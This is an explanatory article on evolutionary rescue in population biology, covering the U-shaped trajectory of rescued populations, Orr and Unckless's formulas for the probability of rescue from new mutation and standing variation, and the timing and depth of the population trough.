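# The U-shaped population trajectory and the probability of evolutionary rescue

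## What is evolutionary rescue, and why does population size trace a U?

Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population that would otherwise have died out recovers through heritable adaptation. A change in conditions, such as a poison, a new disease or a jump in temperature, first leaves most individuals unable to replace themselves, so the population shrinks. If some individuals carry a heritable trait that lets them multiply under the new conditions, their descendants may become numerous before the rest die out, and the population grows back. Biologists have looked for evolutionary rescue in threatened animals and plants, crop pests and tumours, but they see it most clearly in microbes, where it can take a few days.

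Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, followed 60 such episodes in glass vials. They let each population of the bacterium grow for a day in 2 millilitres of broth, then added the antibiotic streptomycin at doses lethal to the vast majority of cells. Over the next 53 hours they took samples, spread them on plates and counted the colonies. In some vials, the count fell until nothing grew on the plates, somewhere between hours 30 and 53. In others, it fell for the first 20 to 30 hours and then rose, with the antibiotic still in the vial. The size of a recovering population therefore traces a U when plotted against time.

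To find out how the surviving populations differed from those that died out, Ramsayer and colleagues took one clone from each population, regrew it for a day and put drops on plates containing streptomycin. They found that 96.8% of the surviving populations were resistant, while 96.4% of those that died out had still been sensitive when last sampled alive. Resistant cells had replaced sensitive ones in the surviving populations, and the broth had not become any safer.

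### The quantities involved

The central quantity is absolute fitness, the mean number of successors an individual leaves per generation. A type grows if its absolute fitness is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Evolutionary biologists more often work with relative fitness, which compares types but does not show whether any of them is growing. Bell's (2017) review of the field, *Evolutionary Rescue*, treats the combination of the two measures as the subject's distinguishing feature. Both matter because a population can adapt in the ordinary sense and still die out. Suppose the common type leaves 0.99 successors per generation and a rare variant leaves 0.995. Natural selection favours the variant, so its share of the population increases, but this only delays extinction somewhat because both types leave fewer than one successor per generation.

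Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, set out the simple model that most later theory builds on. The model has an original type and an adapted type. When conditions change, the population numbers N0, and all or nearly all of it is the original type. The original type's absolute fitness drops to 1 − r, so its numbers fall by a fraction r each generation. (Ecologists normally use r for a rate of growth; here it is a rate of decline.) The adapted type has an advantage s over the original type, so its absolute fitness is (1 − r)(1 + s), or about 1 + s − r when r and s are small. It therefore grows at a rate of about s − r and can rescue the population only if s is greater than r.

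Adapted individuals can come from two sources. Some may already be present when conditions change, as rare carriers of a trait that was useless or even harmful until then; geneticists call this standing variation. Others arise afterwards by new mutation, with a chance u per individual per generation. *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* calls these two routes *having* the right variant and *creating* it. Both are of interest mainly when the adapted type starts out rare. If a tenth of the population could already thrive in the new conditions, extinction would be unlikely.

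For example, the simulations in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) use N0 = 10,000, r = 0.01, s = 0.02 and u = 0.00001. With these values, the original type leaves 0.99 successors per individual and halves about every 69 generations, while the adapted type leaves about 1.01 and doubles in about the same time. At its starting size, the population produces a new adapted copy roughly once every ten generations. This happens less often as the population shrinks, because fewer parents are left to mutate.

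### Two curves that add up to a U

Neither type's own numbers trace a U. The original type only declines, and the adapted type, once it has got going, only increases. The U appears when someone counts both together. For populations that a new mutation rescues, the 2014 paper of Orr and Unckless gives the average total size after t generations as

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-rt} + \frac{r}{s}\cdot\frac{e^{(s-r)t}}{2(s-r)}$$

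where the left-hand term counts the original type and the right-hand term the adapted type. With the numbers above, the two terms become 10,000 shrinking by 1% a generation and 25 growing by 1% a generation.

| Generation | Original type | Adapted type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 100 | 3,679 | 68 | 3,747 |
| 200 | 1,353 | 185 | 1,538 |
| 300 | 498 | 502 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 183 | 1,365 | 1,548 |
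| 500 | 67 | 3,710 | 3,778 |
| 600 | 25 | 10,086 | 10,111 |

(Rounding leaves the row for generation 500 one out.)

The total population stops falling when the adapted type gains individuals as fast as the original type loses them. Around generation 200, the original type loses about 14 individuals per generation and the adapted type gains about 2, so the total is still falling. Around generation 300, the loss and the gain are both about 5, and the total holds steady. By generation 400, the original type loses 2 per generation and the adapted type gains 14, so the total is growing. The adapted type had long been growing at the same per-capita rate while the total fell, so nothing new happened at generation 300 to start the recovery.

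The 25 adapted individuals in the top row come from the formula and are not a literal count. A real rescuing lineage starts from a single copy, usually some generations after the change. Most such lineages die out by chance, and those that survive have tended to multiply unusually fast at first. Starting the curve higher is a simple way to account for this early luck, and it works well once some time has passed. The bottom of the table also needs a caveat, because the adapted type in the model grows exponentially only until it reaches the number of individuals the environment can support, where the right arm of the U flattens out.

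Ramsayer and colleagues measured both curves in a second experiment. They spread each sample on ordinary plates, to count all the living cells, and on plates containing streptomycin, to count the resistant ones. The total fell over the first 48 hours, even in the cultures that later recovered. By hour 48, resistant cells had reached detectable numbers in those cultures, but they never did in the populations that died out.

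Carlson, Cunningham and Westley (2014), in *Evolutionary Rescue in a Changing World*, divide the trajectory into three phases. In the first, the population is poorly adapted to its new conditions and shrinks. In the second, the adapted type is becoming common, but the whole population is small enough to go extinct through chance variation in births and deaths. Many authors mark this zone with a critical population size. In the third, the adapted type predominates and the population grows. In the table, the decline takes up roughly the first 200 generations, the period at low numbers lies around generation 300, and recovery is well under way by generation 400. The boundaries between phases are drawn for convenience, since both underlying curves are smooth throughout.

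A clear U also depends on an abrupt change. If conditions worsen slowly and adaptation keeps pace, average fitness may hardly dip below 1, and the trough may be shallow or missing. Spatial structure can also make the change less abrupt. *The Effect of Habitat Choice on Evolutionary Rescue in Subdivided Populations* (Czuppon, Blanquart and colleagues, 2021) models a landscape whose patches degrade one after another. The more individuals move between these patches, the more gradual the change is for the population as a whole.

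### Only the survivors trace a U

A population that fails to adapt keeps shrinking, so its curve has no right arm. In the running example, the column for the original type gives its average size: 498 at generation 300, 183 at generation 400, 25 at generation 600, and about one individual by generation 920. For a long time, its size is close to that of a population that will recover. At generation 200, a population that will recover has 1,538 members on average and one that will die out has 1,353, a difference that a field biologist with a rough census could easily miss.

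The formula above averages over only the populations that recovered, a condition Orr and Unckless state each time they use it. Their separate formula for the chance of rescue by new mutation gives about 18% in the running example, so the table describes fewer than one population in five.

The average curve of the rescued populations can't be used to tell a population with a fair chance of rescue from one with almost none, because u does not appear in the equation for the curve. If adapted mutations were a hundred times rarer, the chance of rescue would fall from 18% to about 0.2%, but the curve would not change.

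Ramsayer and colleagues' experiments with bacteria support this. In the first, 40% of the populations founded from a single clone recovered, as did 60 to 80% of those founded from a genetically mixed stock. In the second, which used different culture volumes and mostly lower doses, only 31% survived. But the rescued populations in the two experiments traced curves of similar shape. These percentages are known only because the experimenters set up every population themselves and counted the ones that died.

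Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone keeps such a count. Bell describes crickets in Hawaii that a parasitic fly finds by their mating call. Within 20 generations, males had evolved female-like wings, which cannot produce the call, and the crickets persisted. He also describes the American chestnut, which an introduced fungus wiped out across its range with no apparent evolution of resistance. Chestnuts were conspicuous enough for people to record their loss, but many populations disappear unnoticed. Bell judges that in environments people have altered, rescue has failed much more often than it has succeeded. Documented rescues are good evidence that rescue can happen, but estimating how often it happens would also require a count of the populations that died out.

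### Recoveries of other kinds

A U-shaped trajectory is not sufficient evidence of evolutionary rescue, because a population can decline and recover without adapting. The simplest alternative is that conditions improve, as when a drought ends or a drug breaks down, and the original type starts growing again. Immigrants can also replenish a shrinking population, which ecologists call demographic rescue. If a small population is suffering from inbreeding, a few newcomers with different genes can restore the health of its offspring, which is usually called genetic rescue. *Evolutionary tracking is determined by differential selection on demographic rates* distinguishes genetic rescue from evolutionary rescue by mechanism. Genetic rescue works through an increase in genetic variation, while evolutionary rescue works through the increase of an adapted genotype.

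The categories can overlap because immigrants sometimes carry the adapted type. Their arrival adds to the numbers, but the population persists after immigration stops because their descendants can grow in the new conditions.

Plasticity, the ability of individuals to adjust to stress within their own lifetimes without genetic change, is harder to rule out. Bell describes an experiment with *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled green alga, in which evolution in salty water extended a tolerance that was partly there already. Lines that had evolved in salt survived a direct transfer to 20 grams per litre, whereas their ancestors failed at much lower concentrations. But when the ancestors were first acclimated to a little salt, they also survived at 20 grams per litre, while acclimated evolved lines survived at about 40. To establish rescue, an experimenter has to show that the adapted trait is inherited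 and that the population would have died out without it.

There is also disagreement about whether some textbook cases count as "evolutionary". If a dose of antibiotic kills every sensitive cell at once, the few resistant cells already present spread into the empty space. Bell reports the view that this is an ecological process, the release of one type from competition with another, rather than modification by natural selection. The objection matters little under the definition used here, because the population survived through a heritable difference between its members. But the example shows that rescue doesn't always follow the model, in which two types rise and fall side by side over many generations.

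### How the theory developed

In *The Causes of Extinction* (1989), John Maynard Smith described adaptation in a threatened population as a race against extinction, an image that later authors keep returning to. Most theory at the time assumed that population size stayed stable during selection, so it set no time limit on adaptation.

In *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995) compared how long a declining population takes to reach a critically low density with how long natural selection takes to adapt it to the new conditions. If the population reaches that density before it adapts, extinction is probable. The predicted U also comes from this paper, and *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a review, credits Gomulkiewicz and Holt with coining the term "evolutionary rescue". Their analysis was largely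 deterministic, which suits an adapted type that is already fairly common but not one that starts as one or two copies, because such a type usually disappears by chance, whatever its advantage.

Orr and Unckless included that chance in their 2008 paper. They used branching processes, which model family lines that may die out at random, to calculate the probability that at least one adapted lineage survives and saves the population. They concluded that when rescue depends on new mutations at one or a few genes, populations will often decline to extinction. Their 2014 paper described the U-shaped trajectory of the populations that survive.

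People in medicine and agriculture had been dealing with the same process for decades and called it resistance. DDT and similar poisons came into widespread use in the 1940s, resistant insects appeared within a few years, and by the mid-1980s about 500 resistant species had been recorded. Cancer researchers had a mathematical model linking mutation rates to drug resistance in 1979, well before Gomulkiewicz and Holt. In the 1990s HIV researchers were asking whether resistant virus exists before treatment or emerges during it, which is the distinction between standing variation and new mutation. Bell brings these literatures together and reproduces a citation map showing how rarely the medical and conservation papers cite each other. Theorists of antibiotic resistance have mostly asked at which doses resistant cells outcompete sensitive ones, which is a question about relative fitness, whereas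 population biologists ask whether anything can grow at all.

A conservationist hopes that a frog population will adapt to a new fungus, while a doctor hopes that an infection will not adapt to an antibiotic, and a farmer hopes that insects will not adapt to a pesticide. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* points out that pests are well placed to adapt because their populations are large and grow fast, even though resistance is usually absent before the first spraying and has to arise by mutation. The same calculation applies in all these cases. In the model, a threatened population has only two final outcomes, adaptation or extinction, and Orr and Unckless note that their probabilities sum to one. An 18% chance of rescue therefore means an 82% chance of eradication.

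## How likely is rescue?

The 18% chance of rescue in the running example comes from a formula that Orr and Unckless derived in 2008. They worked out how many adapted copies the original type produces by mutation before it dies out, and how likely each is to found a lasting lineage.

### How many adapted copies arise

The original type numbers N0 at generation 0, N0(1 − r) at generation 1, N0(1 − r)² at generation 2 and so on. The sum of this series over all generations is N0/r. In the running example, that is 10,000 divided by 0.01, or one million. The original type therefore gets a million individual-generations of life before it is gone, as many as a stable population of 10,000 gets in 100 generations. Each of them carries a chance u of producing a new adapted copy, so the expected total is

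$$\frac{N_0 u}{r} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 0.00001}{0.01} = 10.$$

Most of the ten copies arise early. On average, five arise by about generation 69, when the original type has halved in number, four more by about generation 230, and one after that.

In a population of constant size, a new copy of the mutation would appear every ten generations indefinitely, and eventually one would spread. A shrinking population produces only a limited number of copies, so Orr and Unckless describe an upper limit on the chance that new mutations will save it.

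### Why most copies are lost

An adapted individual in the example leaves 1.01 successors on average, but a lineage with one member can still easily die out by chance. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, as it usually does when an individual has many offspring that each have a small chance of surviving, about 36% of adapted individuals leave none. A lineage that survives the first generation usually has only one or two members in the second, each of whom faces the same risk. Accidental loss becomes very unlikely only once the lineage has grown large enough, a point called establishment.

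The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the chance of establishment in 1927. His reasoning was that a lineage dies out only if the line of every one of the founder's successors dies out. Let p be the chance that a single copy establishes and 1 + a the mean number of successors it leaves. With Poisson numbers of successors,

$$1 - p = e^{-(1+a)p}.$$

The left side is the chance that the founder's lineage dies out, and the right side is the chance that the founder has no successor whose own line establishes. If p is small, the exponential is close to 1 − (1 + a)p + p²/2, and the equation reduces to p ≈ 2a.

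In a population of constant size, a equals the advantage s, which gives Haldane's result that a new beneficial mutation establishes with probability 2s. In a shrinking population, the adapted type grows at s − r, so the probability is 2(s − r). In the running example, the decline cuts each copy's chance of establishing from 4% to 2%, so 98% of copies disappear even though they are well suited to the new conditions.

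Each member of a lineage has its own 2% chance of leaving descendants that persist, so the lineage is less likely to die out as it grows. A lineage of 10 dies out 82% of the time, but one of 150 dies out less than 5% of the time.

The approximation 2(s − r) fails when the adapted type grows fast. If s − r is 0.5, it gives a probability of 100%, which can't be right because some individuals leave no successors by chance. For such cases Orr and Unckless suggest 1 − exp[−2(s − r)], which gives 63%. Solving Haldane's equation directly gives 58%. At the small growth rate of the running example, the direct solution is 1.97%, so 2(s − r) is accurate enough.

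The factor 2 also depends on how much individuals differ in their number of successors. *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024) includes a proof that, in a continuous-time process where each individual gives birth at rate 1 + s and dies at rate 1, a lineage starting from one individual survives forever with probability s/(1 + s). For a growth rate of 0.01, that is just under 1%, half of Haldane's figure. Wilson, Pennings and Petrov (2017) explain in *Soft Selective Sweeps in Evolutionary Rescue* that more lineages are lost early in this kind of model because the variance in the number of offspring is twice as large. With ten copies and a 1% chance for each, the probability of rescue in the running example would be about 10% instead of 18%. Two populations with the same average growth rates can therefore differ almost twofold in their chance of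 rescue.

### The probability of rescue from new mutation

If the copies succeed or fail independently, the population dies out only when all of them fail. The chance of that is 1 − 2(s − r) multiplied by itself once for each copy, which is close to an exponential. This gives the formula that Orr and Unckless call their most important result:

$$P_{\text{new}} \approx 1 - \exp\left[-\frac{2N_0u(s-r)}{r}\right]$$

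The quantity in the exponent is the expected number of lineages that establish. In the running example, it is ten copies times 2%, or 0.2, so the probability of rescue is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. This is slightly below 20% because a few populations receive two or more establishing lineages, although one is enough for rescue.

The table below shows how the probability responds when one input changes and the others stay as they were.

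| Case | Adapted copies expected | Chance that each establishes | Establishing lineages expected | Probability of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 2% | 0.20 | 18% |
| N0 doubled to 20,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.40 | 33% |
| r lowered to 0.005 | 20 | 3% | 0.60 | 45% |
| r raised to 0.015 | 6.7 | 1% | 0.067 | 6.5% |
| Five adapted copies already present | 15 | 2% | 0.30 | 26% |

Population size and mutation rate appear in the formula only as a product, so doubling u has the same effect as doubling N0. Increasing the number of possible mutations that could rescue the population works like increasing u. If a mutation in any of ten genes could rescue the population, and each gene produced such mutations at rate u, the expected number of establishing lineages would rise from 0.2 to 2 and the chance of rescue to 86%. In diploid organisms, which carry two copies of each gene, 2N0 replaces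 N0 if one mutated copy is enough to confer the advantage.

The rate of decline, r, has a stronger effect than population size because it affects rescue in two ways. A faster decline leaves fewer parents, so fewer adapted copies arise. It also lowers the growth rate of the adapted type, so each copy is more likely to be lost. When r rises from 0.01 to 0.015, the number of copies falls by a third and each copy's chance of escaping loss halves.

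The double effect depends on whether harsher conditions also slow the growth of the adapted type. In Orr and Unckless's model they do, because s is an advantage over the original type, which declines faster in harsher conditions. *Evolutionary Rescue in Structured Populations* (Uecker, Otto and Hermisson, 2014) instead fixes the growth rate of the adapted type, so r affects the chance of rescue only through the number of copies. If the adapted type always grows at 1% in the running example, raising r to 0.015 lowers the chance of rescue to 12.5% rather than 6.5%, and lowering r to 0.005 raises it to 33% rather than 45%. This version better suits a poison to which the adapted type is immune.

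*Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* points out that the degree of stress can also affect how often useful mutations arise and how large their effects are. In a real population, u and s could shift along with r, so the table rows in which only r changes are an idealized case that isolates its effect.

Orr and Unckless checked the formula against simulations in which individuals varied randomly in their number of offspring, with 10,000 simulated populations for each setting. The formula agreed well with the simulations as long as s was moderate. Their numerical examples give lower chances of rescue than the running example because they use lower mutation rates. With N0 = 10,000, s = 0.03, r = 0.01 and one adapted mutation per million individuals, the chance of rescue is 3.9%. If r is 0.02 instead, the chance is 1%. Their conclusion that populations will often fail to adapt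 in time applies to values like these, and would not hold for a bacterial population of a billion cells with the same mutation rate.

### Copies present from the start

If the adapted type has a frequency of p0 when conditions change, there are N0·p0 copies at the start, and each establishes with the same probability as a new copy. By the same argument as before, the chance that at least one establishes is

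$$P_{\text{stand}} \approx 1 - \exp\left[-2N_0p_0(s-r)\right].$$

The two sources contribute independently, and Orr and Unckless combine them into

$$P_{\text{total}} \approx 1 - \exp\left[-\frac{2N_0(s-r)(p_0r+u)}{r}\right].$$

With five copies at the start, the running example has 15 in all, which gives the 26% chance of rescue in the table. The five original copies alone would give 9.5%.

Standing variation is the likelier source of rescue when it supplies more copies, that is, when N0·p0 is greater than N0·u/r. N0 cancels, which leaves the rule

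$$p_0 > \frac{u}{r}.$$

In the running example, u/r is 0.001, or ten copies among 10,000. The advantage s does not appear in the rule because it helps old and new copies equally. Orr and Unckless tested the rule with 100,000 simulated populations, and it predicted the changeover closely.

The starting frequency, p0, depends on how the variant affected fitness before conditions changed. If it was harmful, selection kept removing it while mutation kept replacing it, and its frequency averaged u divided by the fraction by which it reduced fitness. Standing variation then matters more than new mutation if that fraction was smaller than r. In the running example, a variant that used to reduce fitness by 10% would have only one copy and contribute a 2% chance of rescue. One that used to reduce it by 0.5% would have 20 copies and contribute 33%.

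These figures somewhat overstate the chance of rescue because the number of copies fluctuates. An average of ten might mean that some populations have 30 and many have none. Having 30 copies instead of ten raises the chance of rescue by less than having none lowers it, since a second establishing lineage adds nothing to a population that one has already saved. Orr and Unckless averaged over these fluctuations in their 2008 paper. If the mutation reduced fitness by 1% before the environment changed, their formula gives 13% in the running example, compared with 18% for exactly ten copies. The fitness reduction at which old and new copies are equally likely to save the population falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

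Variants that were neutral before the change are the most promising source of rescue, because selection did not keep them rare. With one mutation per million individuals, s = 0.03 and r = 0.01, Orr and Unckless calculate a 10.5% chance of rescue from these neutral variants, compared with 2.2% from variants that previously reduced fitness by 1% and 3.9% from new mutations. They do not settle how often a previously neutral variant would allow a population to survive the new conditions.

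They argue that rescue from standing variation generally depends on the number of copies present, not their frequency. In the running example, a 95% chance of rescue requires about 150 copies at the start, which is 1.5% of a population of 10,000 but only 0.015% of a population of a million.

### When rates change over time

The formula assumes that conditions change once and then stay put. If they go on changing, the number of parents and the chance of establishment vary from one moment to the next, and the product N0·u/r no longer counts the copies correctly. The underlying argument survives, though. The probability of rescue is still one minus the chance that no lineage establishes:

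$$P = 1 - \exp\left[-\int_0^\infty N(t)\,u(t)\,p(t)\,dt\right]$$

Here N(t) is the number of individuals of the original type at time t, u(t) is the rate at which each produces adapted copies, and p(t) is the chance that a copy arising at time t establishes. The integral is the expected number of establishing lineages. If u and p are constant and N shrinks at rate r, the integral again equals 2N0u(s − r)/r.

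Marrec and Bitbol (2020), in *Adapt or perish*, used a formula of this kind for microbes in a gradually deteriorating environment. In their model, the original type's division rate falls along an S-shaped curve from its maximum to zero, while its death rate stays constant. Mutations occur at division, so fewer adapted copies arise as the population shrinks and each cell divides less often. Copies that arise later are more likely to establish, however, because they have a larger advantage over the original type and face less competition. In one version, an adapted type with a constant division rate of 0.5 and a death rate of 0.1 has an 80% chance of establishing if it appears just before the original type is gone, but hardly any copies appear that late.

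Marrec and Bitbol compared the formula with simulations and found that they agreed closely. When the environment deteriorated more slowly, rescue became likely at a lower mutation rate, because the original type lasted longer and produced more copies. How the adapted type's fitness changed over time made little difference, as long as it could grow in the final environment. The calculation is reliable up to roughly one new mutant per generation in a full-sized population. Above that rate, adapted types may already be common when the successful one appears, but rescue is then almost certain anyway.

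In their model, an instantaneous change stops division, so no new mutants can arise and only mutant copies already present can save the population. Orr and Unckless assume a milder change, in which the original type keeps reproducing at slightly less than the replacement rate. The million individual-generations in the running example would produce no new mutants if the population's members survived but no longer reproduced.

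Continuing environmental change can also reduce the chances of a copy that starts out well. *Failure of the fittest* (2026), a theoretical study of asexual populations in a continually changing environment, distinguishes an instantaneous establishment probability from a long-term one. The speed of environmental change determines which of the two governs the success of the most advanced mutations. For rescue, s therefore has to be measured over the period in which a lineage establishes, because its value when the lineage arises may be misleading.

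### Competition for room

In the basic model, adapted individuals multiply from the start as if the original type took up no room. This is a strong assumption, because most adapted copies arise in the early generations, when the population is largest. Orr and Unckless simulated two alternatives in which the adapted type multiplies more slowly the closer the population is to the number the environment can support. In both, fewer populations survived than the formula predicts.

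The shortfall can be large. Wilson and colleagues model an adapted type whose birth rate falls as total numbers approach an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 10,000, the population starts there, and an adapted individual in empty surroundings has a birth rate of 1.1 and a death rate of 1. The adapted type can then grow only once the population has fallen to about 900. If the original type declines by 1% per unit of time, the population takes about 240 units to fall that far. By then the original type has produced over 90% of the adapted copies it will ever produce, all while adapted individuals were dying faster than they reproduced.

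Uecker and colleagues found that under strong competition, a harsher change sometimes makes rescue more likely rather than less. Copies of the rescue mutation that are present from the start must survive until the original type disappears, and they are more likely to do so if it disappears quickly. A slow decline still favors rescue by new mutations, because there are more parents to produce them. When both existing and new mutations contribute, the chance of rescue can be high when the decline is slow or fast, and lowest in between.

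This can happen only if the variant was nearly harmless before the change, so that many copies are present, and crowding strongly limits its growth. In Uecker and colleagues' model, the adapted type's growth rate also stays the same however harsh the change is for the original type. If harsher conditions slowed both types, as in Orr and Unckless's version, they could easily cancel the gain from reduced competition.

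These results qualify a recommendation by Marrec and Bitbol. They argue that where rescue is unwanted, as with antibiotic resistance, the environment should change as fast as possible, and that doctors should avoid raising doses gradually. This is sound advice against resistance that has yet to arise. But if resistant cells are already present and sensitive cells are limiting their growth, quickly removing the sensitive cells may help the resistant ones.

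### Rescue in two steps

The formula also includes only variants that can grow in the new conditions. But a variant that declines more slowly than the original type, such as one that leaves 0.995 successors per generation, has more time to mutate again before it dies out. Its descendants may need only a small further improvement to start growing.

At the running example's mutation rate of 0.00001, this route adds almost nothing to the probability of rescue. The original type would produce ten copies of the intermediate variant before it dies out. Each copy starts a lineage that declines by 0.5% per generation and contains 200 individuals on average before it dies out, so the ten lineages contain 2,000 individuals in total. These produce an average of 0.02 fully adapted copies, each with a 2% chance of establishing. The probability of rescue by this route is therefore about 0.04%, compared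 with 18% for rescue by a single mutation.

Earlier models treated each mutation as about equally rare and concluded that rescue becomes less likely with every additional mutation it requires. Osmond, Otto and Martin (2019), in *Genetic Paths to Evolutionary Rescue and the Distribution of Fitness Effects*, dropped that assumption. They used Fisher's geometric model, which represents an organism as a point in a space of traits and its fitness by its distance from an optimum. Mutations are random steps, and long steps in the right direction are much rarer than short ones. If a change in conditions leaves the population far from the optimum, a single step that restores growth may be so rare that rescue by two shorter steps is more likely.

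Suppose the mutation rates in the running example are changed so that only one individual in a billion carries a new mutation that restores growth in a single step. The expected number of such mutants is 0.001, and the chance of rescue is about 0.002%. Suppose also that growth can be restored in two smaller steps, each with a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000. The original type then produces 100 intermediate lineages with 20,000 members in all, which produce two fully adapted mutants. The chance of rescue by this route is about 4%, roughly two thousand times higher than by the single large step.

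Osmond and colleagues call the intermediates a springboard and sort them by growth rate. Clearly declining intermediates arise most easily, but each lineage is short-lived. Those whose absolute fitness is close to 1 usually disappear quickly too, but a few persist for a very long time by chance and become so numerous that a second mutation is almost certain. A third group could have grown, but would have died out by chance if a second mutation had not arisen in time. The more severe the change in conditions, the more rescue depends on clearly declining intermediates, because fitter ones are too hard to reach from the starting point.

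Two-step rescue became more common in their model as mutation rates rose and as the original type declined faster. It overtook one-step rescue when the population was poorly adapted enough. A formula based on the rate of single mutations sufficient for rescue then underestimates the probability of rescue. The shortfall is hard to account for in practice because it depends on variants that can't sustain themselves and so would look harmless if tested alone.

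No one knows how often real populations take this route. Osmond and colleagues cite experiments in which *Pseudomonas fluorescens* faced the antibiotic nalidixic acid. Nearly a third of the most resistant surviving strains had two mutations, and these tolerated about ten times the dose that single mutants did. This is what the theory predicts at high doses, but few experiments both allow populations to die out and trace the mutations in the survivors.

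None of these calculations covers adaptation in which many genes each make a small contribution. Orr and Unckless consider their results most relevant to microbes and to cases such as insecticide resistance, where one or a few genes are known to be enough.

### When several lineages rescue together

Rescue requires only one establishing lineage, but there may be more. If lineages establish independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the rescue formula gives the chance that this number isn't zero. In the running example, where 0.2 establishing lineages are expected, 82% of populations have none, about 16% have one and just under 2% have two or more. Roughly one rescue in ten therefore involves more than one lineage.

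Wilson and colleagues show that the share of rescues involving several lineages depends only on the probability of rescue. The share is 27% when that probability is 45%, 50% when it is about 72%, and 84% when it is 95%. With the other values of the running example unchanged, a population would have to start with about 63,000 individuals for the share to reach 50%. Rescue therefore typically involves several independent lineages when it was very likely to happen, and usually only one when it was unlikely.

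The number of lineages affects how much of the old population's genetic variety the recovered population keeps. In a hard selective sweep, all its members descend from a single adapted founder, and most of that variety is lost. In a soft sweep, several founders contribute, and some of it survives.

Wilson and colleagues tested their calculations on simulated populations that started with 10,000 individuals, using wide ranges of decline rates, mutation rates and birth rates. The predicted probability of rescue matched the simulations across these ranges, but the predicted share of rescues by several lineages was too high when mutations were rare and the original type declined slowly. In those cases, the first lineage to establish often became numerous enough to crowd out a second before it established, so the lineages were not independent after all.

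This failure had little effect on the probability of rescue, because by the time one adapted lineage can suppress another, the population is already safe. For the same reason, the effect of clonal interference is limited. Orr and Unckless also leave out this competition between different beneficial variants in an asexual population. It affects which adapted type prevails and how many survive. It could affect whether the population survives only if adapted variants were numerous enough to obstruct one another before any had established, and a population with that many adapted variants is unlikely to die out.

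## How deep is the trough, and when does it come?

In the running example, populations that recover shrink to roughly a tenth of their original size before growing again. In 2014, Orr and Unckless derived the average trajectory of such populations, and from it the time of the trough, t_min, and the population's size then, N_min. Simply adding the shrinking original type to the growing adapted type works when the adapted type is common from the start, but gives badly wrong answers when rescue begins with one or a few copies.

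### Why simple addition fails

Suppose k adapted copies are present when conditions change. If chance played no part, the total size after t generations would be

$$N(t) = N_0e^{-rt} + k\,e^{(s-r)t}.$$

With k = 1 and the other values of the running example, this sum has its minimum of 200 individuals at generation 461. In simulations, populations that recovered from a single copy started growing again much sooner and at a much larger size. This agrees with a corrected formula, which gives a minimum of 1,414 individuals at generation 265. The simple sum is close to Gomulkiewicz and Holt's 1995 approach, which was for adapted types common enough that chance hardly mattered.

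The sum fails because its right-hand term is an average over all adapted lineages, including those that have died out. If 100 populations each start with one adapted copy, each copy has an average of about 20 descendants by generation 300, or about 2,000 in all. But about 98 of the lineages have died out by then. The other two have about 1,000 individuals each, and only their populations will recover. An average for rescued populations therefore has to use 1,000 instead of 20.

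In general, the average size of a surviving lineage is the average over all lineages divided by the probability of survival. For a single copy, that probability is 2(s − r), so

$$E[\text{adapted type at } t \mid \text{survival}] \approx \frac{e^{(s-r)t}}{2(s-r)}.$$

The surviving lineage therefore behaves as if it had started with 1/[2(s − r)] copies, which is 50 in the running example.

### Early luck

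John Maynard Smith used this argument in 1971 for a beneficial mutation in a population of constant size. Orr and Unckless adapted it to a shrinking population by replacing s with s − r. The correction reflects how fast the surviving lineages multiply at first, by chance. In the running example, lineages that go on to establish have about 50 members on average after 50 generations, while steady growth at 1% from a single copy would take 391 generations to reach that size. Once a lineage is large, good and bad luck among its members largely cancel out, and it grows at about 1%.

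Boenkost, Hermann and colleagues (2026) analyze the same effect mathematically for populations of constant size in *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves*. Growth at rate s from one copy would take ln(N)/s generations to reach the population size N, but a successful mutation takes only about ln(Ns)/s. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01) in a population of 10,000, that is about 460 generations instead of 920. On the timescale of its whole spread, the mutation seems to jump from one copy to about 1/s copies almost at once and then grow exponentially.

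Their starting number is 1/s rather than 1/(2s) because they use a continuous-time model, in which offspring numbers vary more and each copy is half as likely to establish. The lineages that do establish must have been luckier, so their effective starting number is twice as high. In the running example, this would raise the effective starting number to 100 copies and put the trough at generation 230, with 2,000 individuals. More variable reproduction therefore makes rescue less likely but makes the trough shallower in populations that are rescued.

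A weaker advantage also increases the correction. *Selective Sweeps Under Dominance and Inbreeding* (Hartfield and Bataillon, 2020) calculates the effective starting frequency for organisms that carry two copies of each gene. A rare mutation is almost always paired with an ordinary copy, so its early fate depends on how much advantage a single copy gives. For example, in a population that mates at random, a mutation might give a 5% advantage to individuals with two copies. If one copy gives half that advantage, a successful mutation behaves as if it had started with 20 copies in the population. If one copy gives only a tenth of the advantage, it behaves as if it had started with 100.

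### The trough when adapted copies are already present

Adding the corrected term to the original type gives the average size of populations rescued by standing variation:

$$E[N_t] \approx N_0e^{-rt} + \frac{e^{(s-r)t}}{2(s-r)}$$

The number of copies at the start, k, no longer appears in the result. Having five copies instead of one makes rescue five times as likely, but the population usually recovers through the descendants of just one of them. This holds as long as k is small. With 150 copies in the running example, about three lineages would establish on average. The adapted type would then behave as if it had started with 158 copies, and the simple sum would be nearly right.

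The trough comes where the slope of the curve is zero. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dE[N_t]}{dt} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-rt}\left(e^{st} - 2N_0r\right),$$

which is negative at first, as long as 2N0r is greater than 1, and reaches zero when the exponential has grown to 2N0r. The time of the trough is therefore

$$t_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(2N_0r)}{s},$$

and putting this time back into the curve gives the size

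$$N_{\min} \approx \frac{N_0s}{s-r}\,(2N_0r)^{-r/s}.$$

In the running example, 2N0r is 200. Dividing its natural logarithm, 5.3, by 0.02 puts the trough at generation 265. By then the original type has fallen to 707 individuals and the adapted type has risen to 707, for a total of 1,414.

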